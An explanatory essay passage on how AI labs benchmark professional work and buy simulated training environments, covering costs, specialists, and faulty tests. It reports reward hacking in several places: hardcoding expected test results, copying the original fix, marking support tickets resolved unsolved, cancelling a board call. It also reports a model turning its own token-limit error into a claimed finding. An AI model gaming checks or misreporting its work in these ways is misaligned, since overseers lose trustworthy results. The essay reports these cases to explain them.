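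Foody said on Conversations with Tyler that Mercor chose the tasks by surveying hundreds of specialists in each industry about how much time they spent on activities such as client meetings, online research, analysis and preparing documents. Specialists then wrote prompts and rubrics for each activity. Mercor used time as a rough measure of economic value because employers pay for it. This is sensible for research and analysis, but a single prompt can only cover the preparation for a client meeting.

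The extended version increased the private test set from 50 cases per job to 100. A model grades each answer using the rubric. GPT-5 scored 64% in October 2025, and Foody estimated that scores had risen roughly 25 to 30 percentage points since GPT-4o, a year earlier. He also warned that medicine couldn't tolerate a 30% failure rate. If the 64% is the average share of rubric points earned, as is usual, it doesn't mean that 64% of the answers were good enough to use.

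Cowen objected that a model might beat him on each part of his job but still couldn't combine the parts. Foody agreed that models struggled with long tasks and with using several tools, and said Mercor would soon release a test of both. That test, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from the work of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Brand and Burnham describe one in which the model has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The model's folder also holds files about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside Europe.

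These tasks take a specialist about two hours, far less than GDPval's tasks, but the best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 30%. The irrelevant files probably made the tasks harder. Mercor had also used language models to refine tasks to make them harder for models, which may have made them less typical of real work. Brand and Burnham suspect that the software also held models back, because it gave them 79 tools, many of which only wrapped ordinary Python tools that models could already use.

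Newer models may well do much better. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, mostly in design and multimedia, which took freelancers 29 hours on average. Opus 4.6 produced acceptable work on 4% of them in February. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

### What a fully specified task leaves out

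GDPval gives the model everything it needs to know in the request and files. *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark of professional work, reports that GDPval's graders rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified. This makes comparisons fair, but it leaves out part of the job, which is finding the relevant information. In the warehouse case, a fully specified request might ask the model to compare clause 12 with an attached stock valuation and insurance certificate, then redraft the clause. A real client is more likely to forward the contract and ask, "Can we sign this?" The lawyer would then have to find out what the stock is worth and whether the operator has insurance.

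Patwardhan and colleagues cut requests to 42% of their original length on average to test how much the extra guidance helped. They removed hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a post about the newer benchmark's tax tasks, shows how a correct answer can still be poor advice. In one task, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether October 2026 or January 2027 is the better time to sell it. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break worth up to $250,000, but didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. A good accountant would warn her of this, because sales get delayed.

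GDPval also leaves out work that depends on conversations with colleagues, companies' own software or extensive tacit knowledge. Like APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, it gives the model one request and grades the result, so the model can't ask the client a question or get comments on a draft.

The professionals in the original comparison may also be too easy to match, because many people now use AI at work. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared specialists' work on the 220 public tasks with and without AI. Specialists with AI took about 23% less time. GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, matched or beat the work done with AI only about half as often as the work done without it. A language model judged the work and agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But a lab that wants to replace a lawyer who already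 uses AI clearly has to meet a higher standard than GDPval's.

### Occupations that nobody tests

All these benchmarks cover a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* used a language model to match prompts from 29 benchmarks to the 18,797 tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for 923 occupations. It counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. Only 924 tasks, across 208 occupations, met that standard.

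Even in those 208 occupations, most of the work is untested. They have an average of 4.4 covered tasks each, while the average occupation in the database has about 20 tasks in total. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Much of that time must go on physical work or dealing with people face to face, which these benchmarks weren't designed to test. But office work has gaps too. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three jobs to a similar degree.

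Mercor understates coverage because it left out benchmarks that models have already mastered and most of those without public tasks, and limited how many it included from each group of jobs. It calls the results provisional. Mercor also sells tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the pattern it found is plausible because large, high-paying labour markets attract benchmark builders first.

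Some benchmark developers think broad coverage is the wrong aim. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from fields where the strongest models earn back their high cost. Their benchmark, *GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch. Choosing fields this way may be good for predicting AI companies' revenue, but if labs improve what they measure, it also gives them less reason to buy data from an insurance specialist or a court clerk.

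### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, avoids some of these problems by testing models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the job over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65%.

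Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 crammed too much into its chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer produced a simple chart.

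Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

That same month, OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, included a section titled "Professional outputs that match industry standards". The heading and Epoch's results can both be accurate because they use different standards. GDPval's graders choose the piece of work they prefer, so a model can win with a flawed report if the professional's report has worse flaws or just looks duller. An employer who needs a report to be right will send it back for one serious error, even if the rest is good.

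When an attempt counts as a success only if it meets every criterion, a model can fail most tasks even if it gets most of the details right. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a Surge benchmark of 70 spreadsheet tasks, uses this standard, and the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 38.3% of attempts. The tasks have about 11 criteria each, so a model that met 92% of the criteria would get about the same result if its errors were independent (0.92¹¹ is 40%). Errors probably cluster in the harder tasks, in which case the true share of criteria met is lower than 92%.

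Epoch's staff also know things a GDPval grader doesn't, such as what Epoch has already published and what a chart is meant to show readers. This makes their standard realistic, but it comes from one small research organisation, and an insurance office might find the same models much more or much less useful.

The average also excludes a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models usually do well, the average score could stay at 65% while Epoch's staff hand over more of their work to models.

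## 2026: building simulated workplaces in which models practise

Testing a model on real work shows a lab what the model does badly. To improve, the model has to attempt similar work thousands of times and have each attempt scored. No company would let it do that with real customers, email accounts and money. Labs therefore buy simulated workplaces, called environments, where mistakes do no harm. Scale AI reports that nearly half of its new data projects involve these environments.

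### What a lab buys

The lab gets a copy of some software with records already in it, a set of tasks, and a verifier for each task. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people from labs and environment companies for an Epoch AI newsletter, describe copies of Excel, a Bloomberg terminal and Airbnb. In the Airbnb copy, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Depending on the environment, the model clicks and types as a person would or calls the software's functions directly.

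One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often has only one task because setting up another code repository takes relatively little work.

Labs use environments mainly for reinforcement learning. One employee of an environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Labs can also use successful attempts as demonstrations, which helps when good attempts are easy to produce but hard to grade reliably.

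A simulated workplace has to respond to whatever the model does. According to 虎嗅网, many suppliers still deliver static material, in which a person has worked through the task beforehand and fixed every step. A model can imitate those steps but can't practise the task, because the software may have no next screen to show if the model tries another route.

### Arranging a business trip

虎嗅网 gives the example of a boss who writes only that they want to meet someone in Shanghai next week and asks for help arranging it. Suppose a provider builds this task around Lin, a boss who works in Beijing.

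The starting state is a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system. In an email from three weeks ago, Lin promised to visit a supplier named Chen. Chen later emailed that he was free only on Wednesday afternoon or Thursday morning. Lin has a board call on Wednesday at 3 p.m., and a file of company rules limits hotels to 800 yuan a night, but Lin's request includes none of these details.

In a good attempt, the model searches the messages, works out that Lin means Chen, and rules out Wednesday because of the board call. It asks Chen whether Thursday at ten would suit him and waits for the answer. Then it books a train for Wednesday evening, a hotel and a return ticket, puts everything in the calendar and sends Lin the itinerary.

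Each action changes the simulated workplace. When the model emails Chen, the message appears in the sent folder and a simulated Chen replies. When it buys a ticket, one fewer seat is available and a confirmation arrives. If it proposes meeting on Wednesday at three, Chen accepts, and Lin now has two meetings at once.

At the end, the verifier inspects the records instead of relying on the model's account of what it did. A program can check that the meeting is on Thursday, the tickets fit around it, the hotel is within the limit and the board call hasn't moved. Checks on an email need to cover its recipient and any attachment, as well as whether it was sent. A model grader can apply a rubric to the rest, such as whether the message to Chen was polite and whether the itinerary leaves time to get across Shanghai. Some tasks have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have more than 100, according to 虎嗅网.

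Before the next attempt, the software has to restore the mailbox, the calendar, the seats and the date. Attempts that run at the same time also need separate copies of these, or one could buy the last train seat that another needs.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how companies divide this work. Software engineers build the environment, while specialists create, describe and grade the work that models do in it. For the Shanghai trip, the division might look like this:

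| Part | Programmer | Person who has arranged business trips |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Loads emails and calendar entries with consistent dates | Decides what an assistant would know and where the clues would be |
| Actions | Builds the search, email and booking functions | Decides what an assistant may do without asking |
| Consequences | Makes each booking change the seats, calendar and inbox | Describes how Chen would react to a late or vague message |
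| Checks | Writes code that compares the final records with the requirements | Decides what counts as done and which mistakes are serious |
| Reset | Restores every record and keeps attempts apart | Has no part in this |

### How the specialist's work changes

A specialist who writes a rubric for a contract review can put all the facts in the prompt, but one who builds an environment has to hide them where a colleague would find them in a real job. For the warehouse contract, the lawyer might mention the value of the vaccine stock halfway down an email about something else, and file an expired insurance certificate next to the current one.

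OpenAI collects material of this kind through Project Stagecraft. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, quoting Business Insider, reports that Handshake pays freelancers at least $50 an hour for it, in fields including animal husbandry, music composition and commercial flying. The project uses about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, according to Digital Today. Each freelancer invents a "job persona" from their own experience and writes a request as if to a colleague, with the context, goals, reference material and work to be delivered.

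Many simulated tasks also need to include other people. In a talk published by Sequoia Capital as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody said that most people he asks estimate that 60 or 70% of their tasks involve others, but that perhaps 1% of evaluations test this. These are rough guesses, but the gap is clearly large. Kourabi and Patel describe a programming environment in which a change request arrives on Slack halfway through the job.

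A specialist can play the customer or colleague while the team tries out a task. Training needs far more replies than a person could write, so a language model has to take over the role, and the specialist briefs it on what the character knows, wants and won't mention unless asked. If the character agrees to everything, the model being trained may learn that people always accept its first proposal.

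The specialist also has to look for shortcuts. If the verifier checks only that Lin has a ticket for a train that reaches Shanghai before the meeting, a model could pass by buying a seat on every train that week. It could also make room for a Wednesday meeting by cancelling the board call. A programmer might overlook this, but an experienced assistant would never cancel the call without asking. Foody said that Mercor runs the customer's model ten times on a task, scores the attempts, and has people and AI systems check whether the scores make sense.

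Foody argued that a model can't reliably write the criteria for its own mistakes. If a lab wants to improve Claude Fable, he said, Fable might get half of the criteria right and half wrong, which would be useless for training. Mercor profits if he's right. He made exceptions for some programming tasks and for cases where a stronger model teaches a weaker one. He also said that models do much of the work of filling environments with documents, so specialists increasingly supply the outline and correct the result.

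### Mercor buys Deeptune

Mercor had plenty of specialists but needed more of the software that simulates workplaces. On July 9, 2026, it announced that it was buying Deeptune, a New York company that builds what its chief executive, Tim Lupo, calls "training gyms" (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). In *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, Foody (2026) wrote that Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years, from spreadsheets to Salesforce, and that Mercor was already a customer. Mercor's specialists would supply the tasks and verifiers for these applications.

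Mercor and Deeptune didn't disclose the price of the acquisition. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that Foody had put his own money into Deeptune's $43 million funding round a few months earlier, largely because he already hoped to buy the company. The deal was Mercor's second of this kind in 2026. In February, Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026) announced the purchase of a company that makes training data, benchmarks and environments.

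Foody's plans go beyond copying single applications and amount to simulating whole companies, including the staff. In the Sequoia talk, he described a "world" as all the messages, slides, documents and spreadsheets that a real project or company would have. He wants to cover every kind of world, application and task in the economy, add virtual coworkers, and move from tasks that take a person a few hours to ones that take 100 or even 1,000 hours.

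The environment he showed was much smaller, covering a single legal project. A simulated company is harder to build because its records have to agree. If a customer cancels an order in March, the sales system, the accounts and the warehouse manager's emails should all reflect it, and they should still agree after the model has spent a simulated month changing things. Copying the software doesn't make the records consistent, which is one reason real companies' records are valuable.

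### Where realistic records come from

Specialists can reconstruct records from memory. For the legal project, lawyers from large firms such as Latham & Watkins wrote a scenario based on a real case. They also outlined the whole data room, the shared folder of documents for a deal or dispute, down to the file sizes. Models helped fill it in, and the result went into copies of Google's office software. In one task, the model has to find an oil tanker company's maximum liability.

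Reconstruction gives the provider control over what the model sees. But people remember their work as tidier than it was, and a lawyer who invents 200 emails will probably leave out the misunderstandings and abandoned drafts found in a real inbox.

Companies that have closed can supply real workplace records. cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and Jira project-tracking records through SimpleClosure, a firm that helps companies shut down. beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data* quotes Forbes's account of the sale. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* gives the top price for such records as $100,000 in one place and hundreds of thousands of dollars in another.

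One buyer, the Chinese provider Humanlaya, looks for bankrupt companies that had about 100 employees at their peak, according to 虎嗅网. A company of that size leaves evidence of how departments dealt with one another, such as a customer's complaint, the argument it caused and the eventual repair. The provider then has to rebuild those connections in working software.

Old records show what employees did but often not why, so a specialist may still have to explain the choices. The simulated business also can't show whether a different choice would have made more money. And if the sellers are mostly failed start-ups, a model will learn more from the records about small technology companies than about hospitals or warehouses.

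Real deals are another source. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* describes a benchmark of 88 problems about checking a company before buying it. Halluminate used anonymised data from private transactions, and working finance professionals wrote and reviewed the problems. Businesses that run AI applications can also sell records of what their users did. 虎嗅网 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one such record and around 10,000 yuan for a complete work process.

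### Work from past jobs

In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was asking contractors, through Handshake, to upload real work from their past and current jobs. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this as a way to test how well OpenAI's systems handle real tasks. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* adds that the material would also help train models, and that contractors had to include the original request with the finished work. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI wanted the actual files, including presentations, spreadsheets and code, not summaries.

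These files are valuable because nobody made them for an AI company. But the contractor often has no right to share them, since an employer or client may own the work and a confidentiality agreement may cover it. OpenAI told contractors to remove proprietary and personal information first, and gave them a tool for this called "Superstar Scrubbing". Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 still saw a serious risk, because OpenAI was relying on each contractor to recognise what was confidential.

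That's hard to do well. The lawyer in the warehouse case could delete the names of the vaccine maker and the operator, but the file would still show how a client with $2 million of vaccine in storage negotiates and what it will accept. The operator might recognise the deal at once. Removing those details too would protect the client but make the file much less useful.

The sale of closed companies' records raises the same problem for people who never agreed to take part. Landymore points out in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that the messages come from former employees' working lives, while the founders get the money. SimpleClosure says that its sales service removes personally identifiable information, according to Index.vn. In a company of 100 people, though, a former colleague could probably tell who wrote a complaint about a particular manager, even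 with the names removed.

Reconstructed cases reduce the risk but don't remove it. The lawyers who built Mercor's data room started from real projects, so they also had to decide how much to change.

### What environments cost

A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel. They report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees had seen prices of around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack.

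The tasks can cost more than the software. Several interviewees gave a range of $200 to $2,000 per task and said $20,000 was possible but rare. At $2,000 each, 500 tasks in the Slack copy would cost $1 million. Foody gave a wider range for Mercor, $50 to $10,000. By his account, a task that takes a specialist ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500. At the 33% margin Mercor earned in the second quarter of 2026, the lab would pay about $2,240.

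A lab that wants to stop its rivals from training on the same tasks has to buy exclusive rights, which cost four to five times as much as shared ones, according to two founders.

Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, partly to drive prices down, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. Google DeepMind leaves much of the buying to individual research teams. Google has an unusual advantage because it owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets and doesn't need to copy them.

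Total spending is much less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but this doesn't show that it spent that much. Foody said that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 per task, one such lab would pay $100 million a month, but Mercor's revenue from all its customers in June was about $167 million, so either tasks bought at that scale are usually much cheaper or very few labs buy so many. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Chinese labs reportedly spend $500 million a year with American data companies, but that total includes other kinds of data, with no separate figure for environments.

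The lab also pays for the computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task and that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $480 per task, or $2,400 if the lab uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if labs decide to pay more for good ones. But it is right that bad tasks waste computing, because a broken task uses as much as a working one.

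### Tests that reject correct work

Programming tasks offer the best public evidence about broken verifiers, because anyone can inspect the tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of each problem and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

OpenAI audited 138 of these problems, with at least six experienced software engineers reviewing each, and found material faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests requires a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair fails if it uses another name. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One description covers only one bug, in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three. The other seven had various faults.

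The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems. OpenAI picked them because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. If all the other problems were sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty, which is still a lot given that three experts had checked every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

Faulty tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which together are worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

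OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but then found similar faults in it and withdrew the recommendation. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of 731 problems (34.1%) broken, while a review by AI agents and researchers found 200 (27.4%). Some problems had the opposite fault, with tests so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. The best model had scored 80.3%, so if 30% of the problems are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

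These benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote to check their own repairs, so tests written for training may be better. But faulty tests do more harm in training, because they would reinforce a lucky guess at the name "get_annotation" over an equally good repair that used a different name. As with answer keys, an independent solver can expose many of these faults. This check is especially useful when the model never passes, since the task may be impossible.

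### Faulty software and rewards for unfinished work

Even a perfect verifier gives misleading scores if the simulated environment's software fails. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes environments that crash under light use, return old data or keep records from the previous attempt. In one example, a sales system shows the model data that is several minutes old. The model acts sensibly on it, loses points, and learns to avoid the correct procedure.

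Small faults add up over a long task. Suppose arranging Lin's trip takes 40 actions and the software fails on 0.5% of them. The chance that an attempt hits at least one failure is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. Auriel W recommends fixing the software before blaming the model if more than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment. To stay within that limit, the software could fail on no more than about one action in 780.

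Kourabi and Patel report that the systems behind the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environments at once during training. Some teams' environments crashed under this kind of load in 2025, according to 虎嗅网, but such failures had become much less common by late 2026. Quality still varies a lot. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to produce buggy, useless copies of websites.

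A model can also earn rewards without doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency, defines reward hacking as settling on unintended solutions that score highly. If a programming environment checks only whether tests pass, a model can write the expected results directly into the code. It may also find the original fix in the project's later history, if the builder forgot to remove it. In Auriel W's customer-support example, the environment rewards the model when a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved", so the model learns to click "resolve" without solving the customer's problem.

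Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of quality, and one founder said checking for it takes many rounds. Models have become less prone to reward hacking, but training can still reinforce any shortcut they find. A better check for the support desk would look at whether the customer received the refund or could log in again. Someone who has worked on a support desk will know which of these outcomes matters and that some tickets should stay open.

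### Training with and without the purchase

Labs can test an environment with an ablation, as they do with other data, by training one copy of a model with the environment and another without it. The second copy needs other tasks to practise on, so that both get the same amount of training. Otherwise the lab may credit the environment with gains that any extra training would have produced.

If the model improves on new trips in the same booking system, it may have learned to arrange travel or just where the buttons are in that system. The lab can find out which by testing both copies in software that neither has used. It should also rerun older tests, in case the model has become worse at something else.

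*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026) describes a Surge AI environment that simulates a customer-support organisation, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records and other items. After one pass through the training tasks, the open model GLM 4.6 passed 36.8% of unseen tasks in the environment, up from 25.4%. It also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks, so it evidently learned something more general than how to use Surge's software. The paper credits the realistic work, the varied tasks and the specialists' rubrics, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much each contributed.

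Foody reported a larger gain in the Sequoia talk. Mercor trained GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks in the style of APEX-Agents, and its score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Scores also rose on GDPval and the original APEX, neither of which uses data rooms. The computing cost about $500,000, or roughly $280 per task. If a lab had paid $2,000 for each task, the data would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing. Foody didn't explain how Mercor kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks. Both results also come from companies that sell environments.

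Smaller gains are hard to tell from luck. Suppose the copy trained without the purchased tasks passes 25% of 200 test tasks and the copy trained with them passes 30%. If the two copies were equally good, a gap of at least five points would still appear about one time in four. With 2,000 test tasks, it would appear less than one time in 1,000. A lab that buys a few hundred tasks may therefore need to test on more tasks than it bought to know whether the purchase worked.

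The lab also can't tell from a positive result how many more tasks to buy. To find out, it can train separate copies of the model on a quarter, half and all of the tasks. If the copy trained on half does nearly as well as the copy trained on all of them, buying more tasks of the same kind will probably add little.

Providers often can't run these comparisons themselves, because they don't know what the lab does with their work. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning or to produce demonstrations, the founder said that would be "pretty hard to answer".

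## How long specialists stay useful once models learn from them

Once a model can reliably arrange Lin's trip to Shanghai, its lab has little reason to buy more tasks about business trips. The assistant who helped write the task then needs something new to teach, and people in the industry disagree about how long specialists will be able to find it.

### Why demand might last, and why it might not

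Providers expect plenty more work. As models improve, people give them longer jobs, and nobody has written down much of what those jobs involve. Foody predicted on Conversations with Tyler that models would take a long time to absorb all of Cass Sunstein's taste in legal questions. He says in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* that Mercor plans to grow its pool of contractors "by many orders of magnitude". Two orders of magnitude would take it from about 30,000 people to 3 million. According to 虎嗅网, which interviewed Mahapatra, Mercor estimates that frontier labs have only 2–5% of the data they need, so they would need 20 to 50 times what they have now.

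The estimate is hard to interpret because it depends on how much work labs need from specialists. If models learn to write good contract tasks, labs will need fewer from lawyers, and the percentage will rise even if lawyers do no more work. Mercor also has an obvious interest in a low figure.

The opposing argument is that a lab won't pay twice for something it has to teach a model only once. Foody used the same fact to justify paying poets $150 an hour, pointing out that they teach a model a skill once and it can then use that skill with billions of users. 虎嗅网 reports that after a provider delivers one branch of law, the lab's next order is for another branch. The lab can also get more out of the data it has bought, for example by reworking 100,000 items into 300,000. One model-training team told 虎嗅网 that 10,000 to 100,000 good items are enough to make a model fairly strong in a specialised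 field.

How long that work lasts depends on how many people share it. If each item took 15 hours, like the contract reviews, 10,000 items would take 150,000 hours. Working 15 hours a week each, 50 lawyers would need almost four years to finish, and 1,000 lawyers would need ten weeks. The shorter period seems more likely, because many items take far less time and labs are usually in a hurry.

Labs can also transfer a skill to later models. 虎嗅网 describes a published DeepSeek method in which a single student model learns from several teacher models, each strong in one field. A lab with a teacher model that is good at contracts might train its next model without more feedback from lawyers.

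Models still have many fields left to learn. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in more than 30 fields, or roughly 1,700 per field. That is well short of 10,000, although it excludes exclusive work and other providers' tasks. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether labs move into new fields faster than models learn the old ones, and whether models can start on a new field without specialists.

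### Which parts of the work models can already do

Applying a standard is the easiest part of a specialist's work to hand over to a model. In Scale AI's PRBench study, two OpenAI models agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so a lab rarely needs a lawyer to check each answer against each criterion. But people still have to notice when the grader goes wrong. Mercor (2026) revised APEX-Agents in September and changed its grader to deal with "scattergunning", in which an agent lists many possible answers in the hope that one is right. Mercor's researchers marked 1,407 criteria from 337 attempts by hand and used them to improve the new grader's instructions, holding back 354 for testing. On those 354, the grader became more accurate overall, but it wrongly failed 8.0% of the criteria that an attempt had met, up from 5.3%.

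Models can also draft rubrics if an expert supplies the answer. In the small HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, these rubrics worked about as well as human-written ones, while rubrics drafted without an expert's answer did worse. The expert's knowledge evidently still mattered, even when a model wrote the criteria.

Making new versions of purchased tasks works well as long as they don't have to be harder than the originals. VeRA's new mathematics problems were reliable at the original difficulty, but many of the harder ones failed the first checks.

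Models can generate simulated workplaces too. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training, started with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments and kept only about 2,000. The team discarded every task that neither the starting model nor a much stronger one ever solved, because it had no evidence that a solution existed. It also dropped tasks that the model in training always or never solved. The first filter removes broken tasks, but also any sound task too hard for the stronger model. A specialist who has done the job can vouch that a task is solvable even if no model has solved it yet. This is probably the best argument for still paying specialists at the frontier, where the lab has no stronger model to test tasks with.

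Models have done worst at designing a test from scratch. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to invent new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Specialists are paid for much the same skill when they decide what a model should be able to do and how to tell whether it can. But the result concerns tests of AI research, and a model might do better at designing a test for insurance clerks.

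Models can already do some of the work of checking what people produce. GPT-6 Astra found errors that physicists had made in their own solutions for TheoPhysEval. Mercor now has coding agents read records of attempts at tasks in its simulated workplaces and look for faults in the simulation, such as a PowerPoint tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. A lab might therefore keep hiring specialists to set the hardest tasks while using models for much of the review.

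### What 874 specialist tasks bought

In January 2026, Mercor published *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026), which reported that a small amount of specialist work had nearly doubled a model's pass rate. Mercor supplied 874 tasks set in 50 simulated workplaces, and a company called Applied Compute trained the open model GLM 4.6 on them in a single pass. The test was all 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, which Mercor also made and which shares no tasks or workplaces with the training data.

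GLM 4.6 initially passed 3.8% of the tasks, or about 18 of 480, and it still failed more than nine in ten after its pass rate nearly doubled. According to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so the pass rate doesn't count partial progress. The average score, which gives credit for each criterion, also nearly doubled from 12.1%, which makes it less likely that the improvement was luck. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that people in the industry have reported, the 874 tasks would have cost a lab about $175,000 to $1.75 million.

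Larger sets of tasks produced larger gains. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up with almost 2,000 tasks, the source of the 26.6% in corporate law that Foody cited in his Sequoia talk. In September, Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reported that training on 1,928 tasks raised the pass rate of the much stronger Qwen3.5-397B from 16.1% to 27.3%. Mercor released that model and the training code, so outsiders can repeat the test.

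Much of what the models learned had little to do with law or banking. Before training, GLM 4.7 often failed to read the right documents and ran code in 19% of its attempts, which rose to 98% after training. In both later experiments, scores on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam hardly changed, so the training evidently added little academic knowledge. Mercor also raised the average score of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training, by fixing the software and the way the model used it. Mercor estimated that one training pass through the specialist tasks with the unfixed software would have gained about as much.

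Some of the change does look like professional judgement. One legal task is to decide whether a company's payments to its shareholders comply with US tax law. The original GLM 4.6 assumed that the payments matched the shareholders' stakes and declared the company substantially compliant. The trained version read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the sums and found that one shareholder had received too much. A good tax lawyer would have done the same, though this is a single example chosen by Mercor.

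All three experiments compare a trained model with its untrained version, so none of them can show whether model-made tasks would have worked as well. Such tasks might have been enough for basic skills such as finding files and using tools. *Rufus-Air*'s developers used synthetic environments to train their model in these skills before moving on to other agent skills. If so, a lab would get more for its money by using specialists' tasks later, when only a specialist such as a tax lawyer would notice the model's remaining mistakes.

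Specialists' grading can support even more training when the task is narrow. Bansal and colleagues at Vanguard condensed about 100 search queries graded by specialists into one rubric, then trained a model on 79,000 questions, with eight rewritten queries for each. One full pass through those questions means scoring 632,000 queries, more than 6,000 for every one the specialists graded.

Foody and colleagues point out that GLM 4.6's performance rose almost in a straight line as it trained on more tasks, and they expect more data to keep helping. That is plausible for a model that fails nine tasks in ten. The trend is weaker evidence about frontier models, which have far fewer of these tasks left to learn.

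### Models against recruited AI researchers

Labs know AI research better than any other profession, so it is a good field in which to look for the point where experts have little left to teach. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The eight tasks were open-ended problems, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same coding agent did all the programming. Each run had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours in total.

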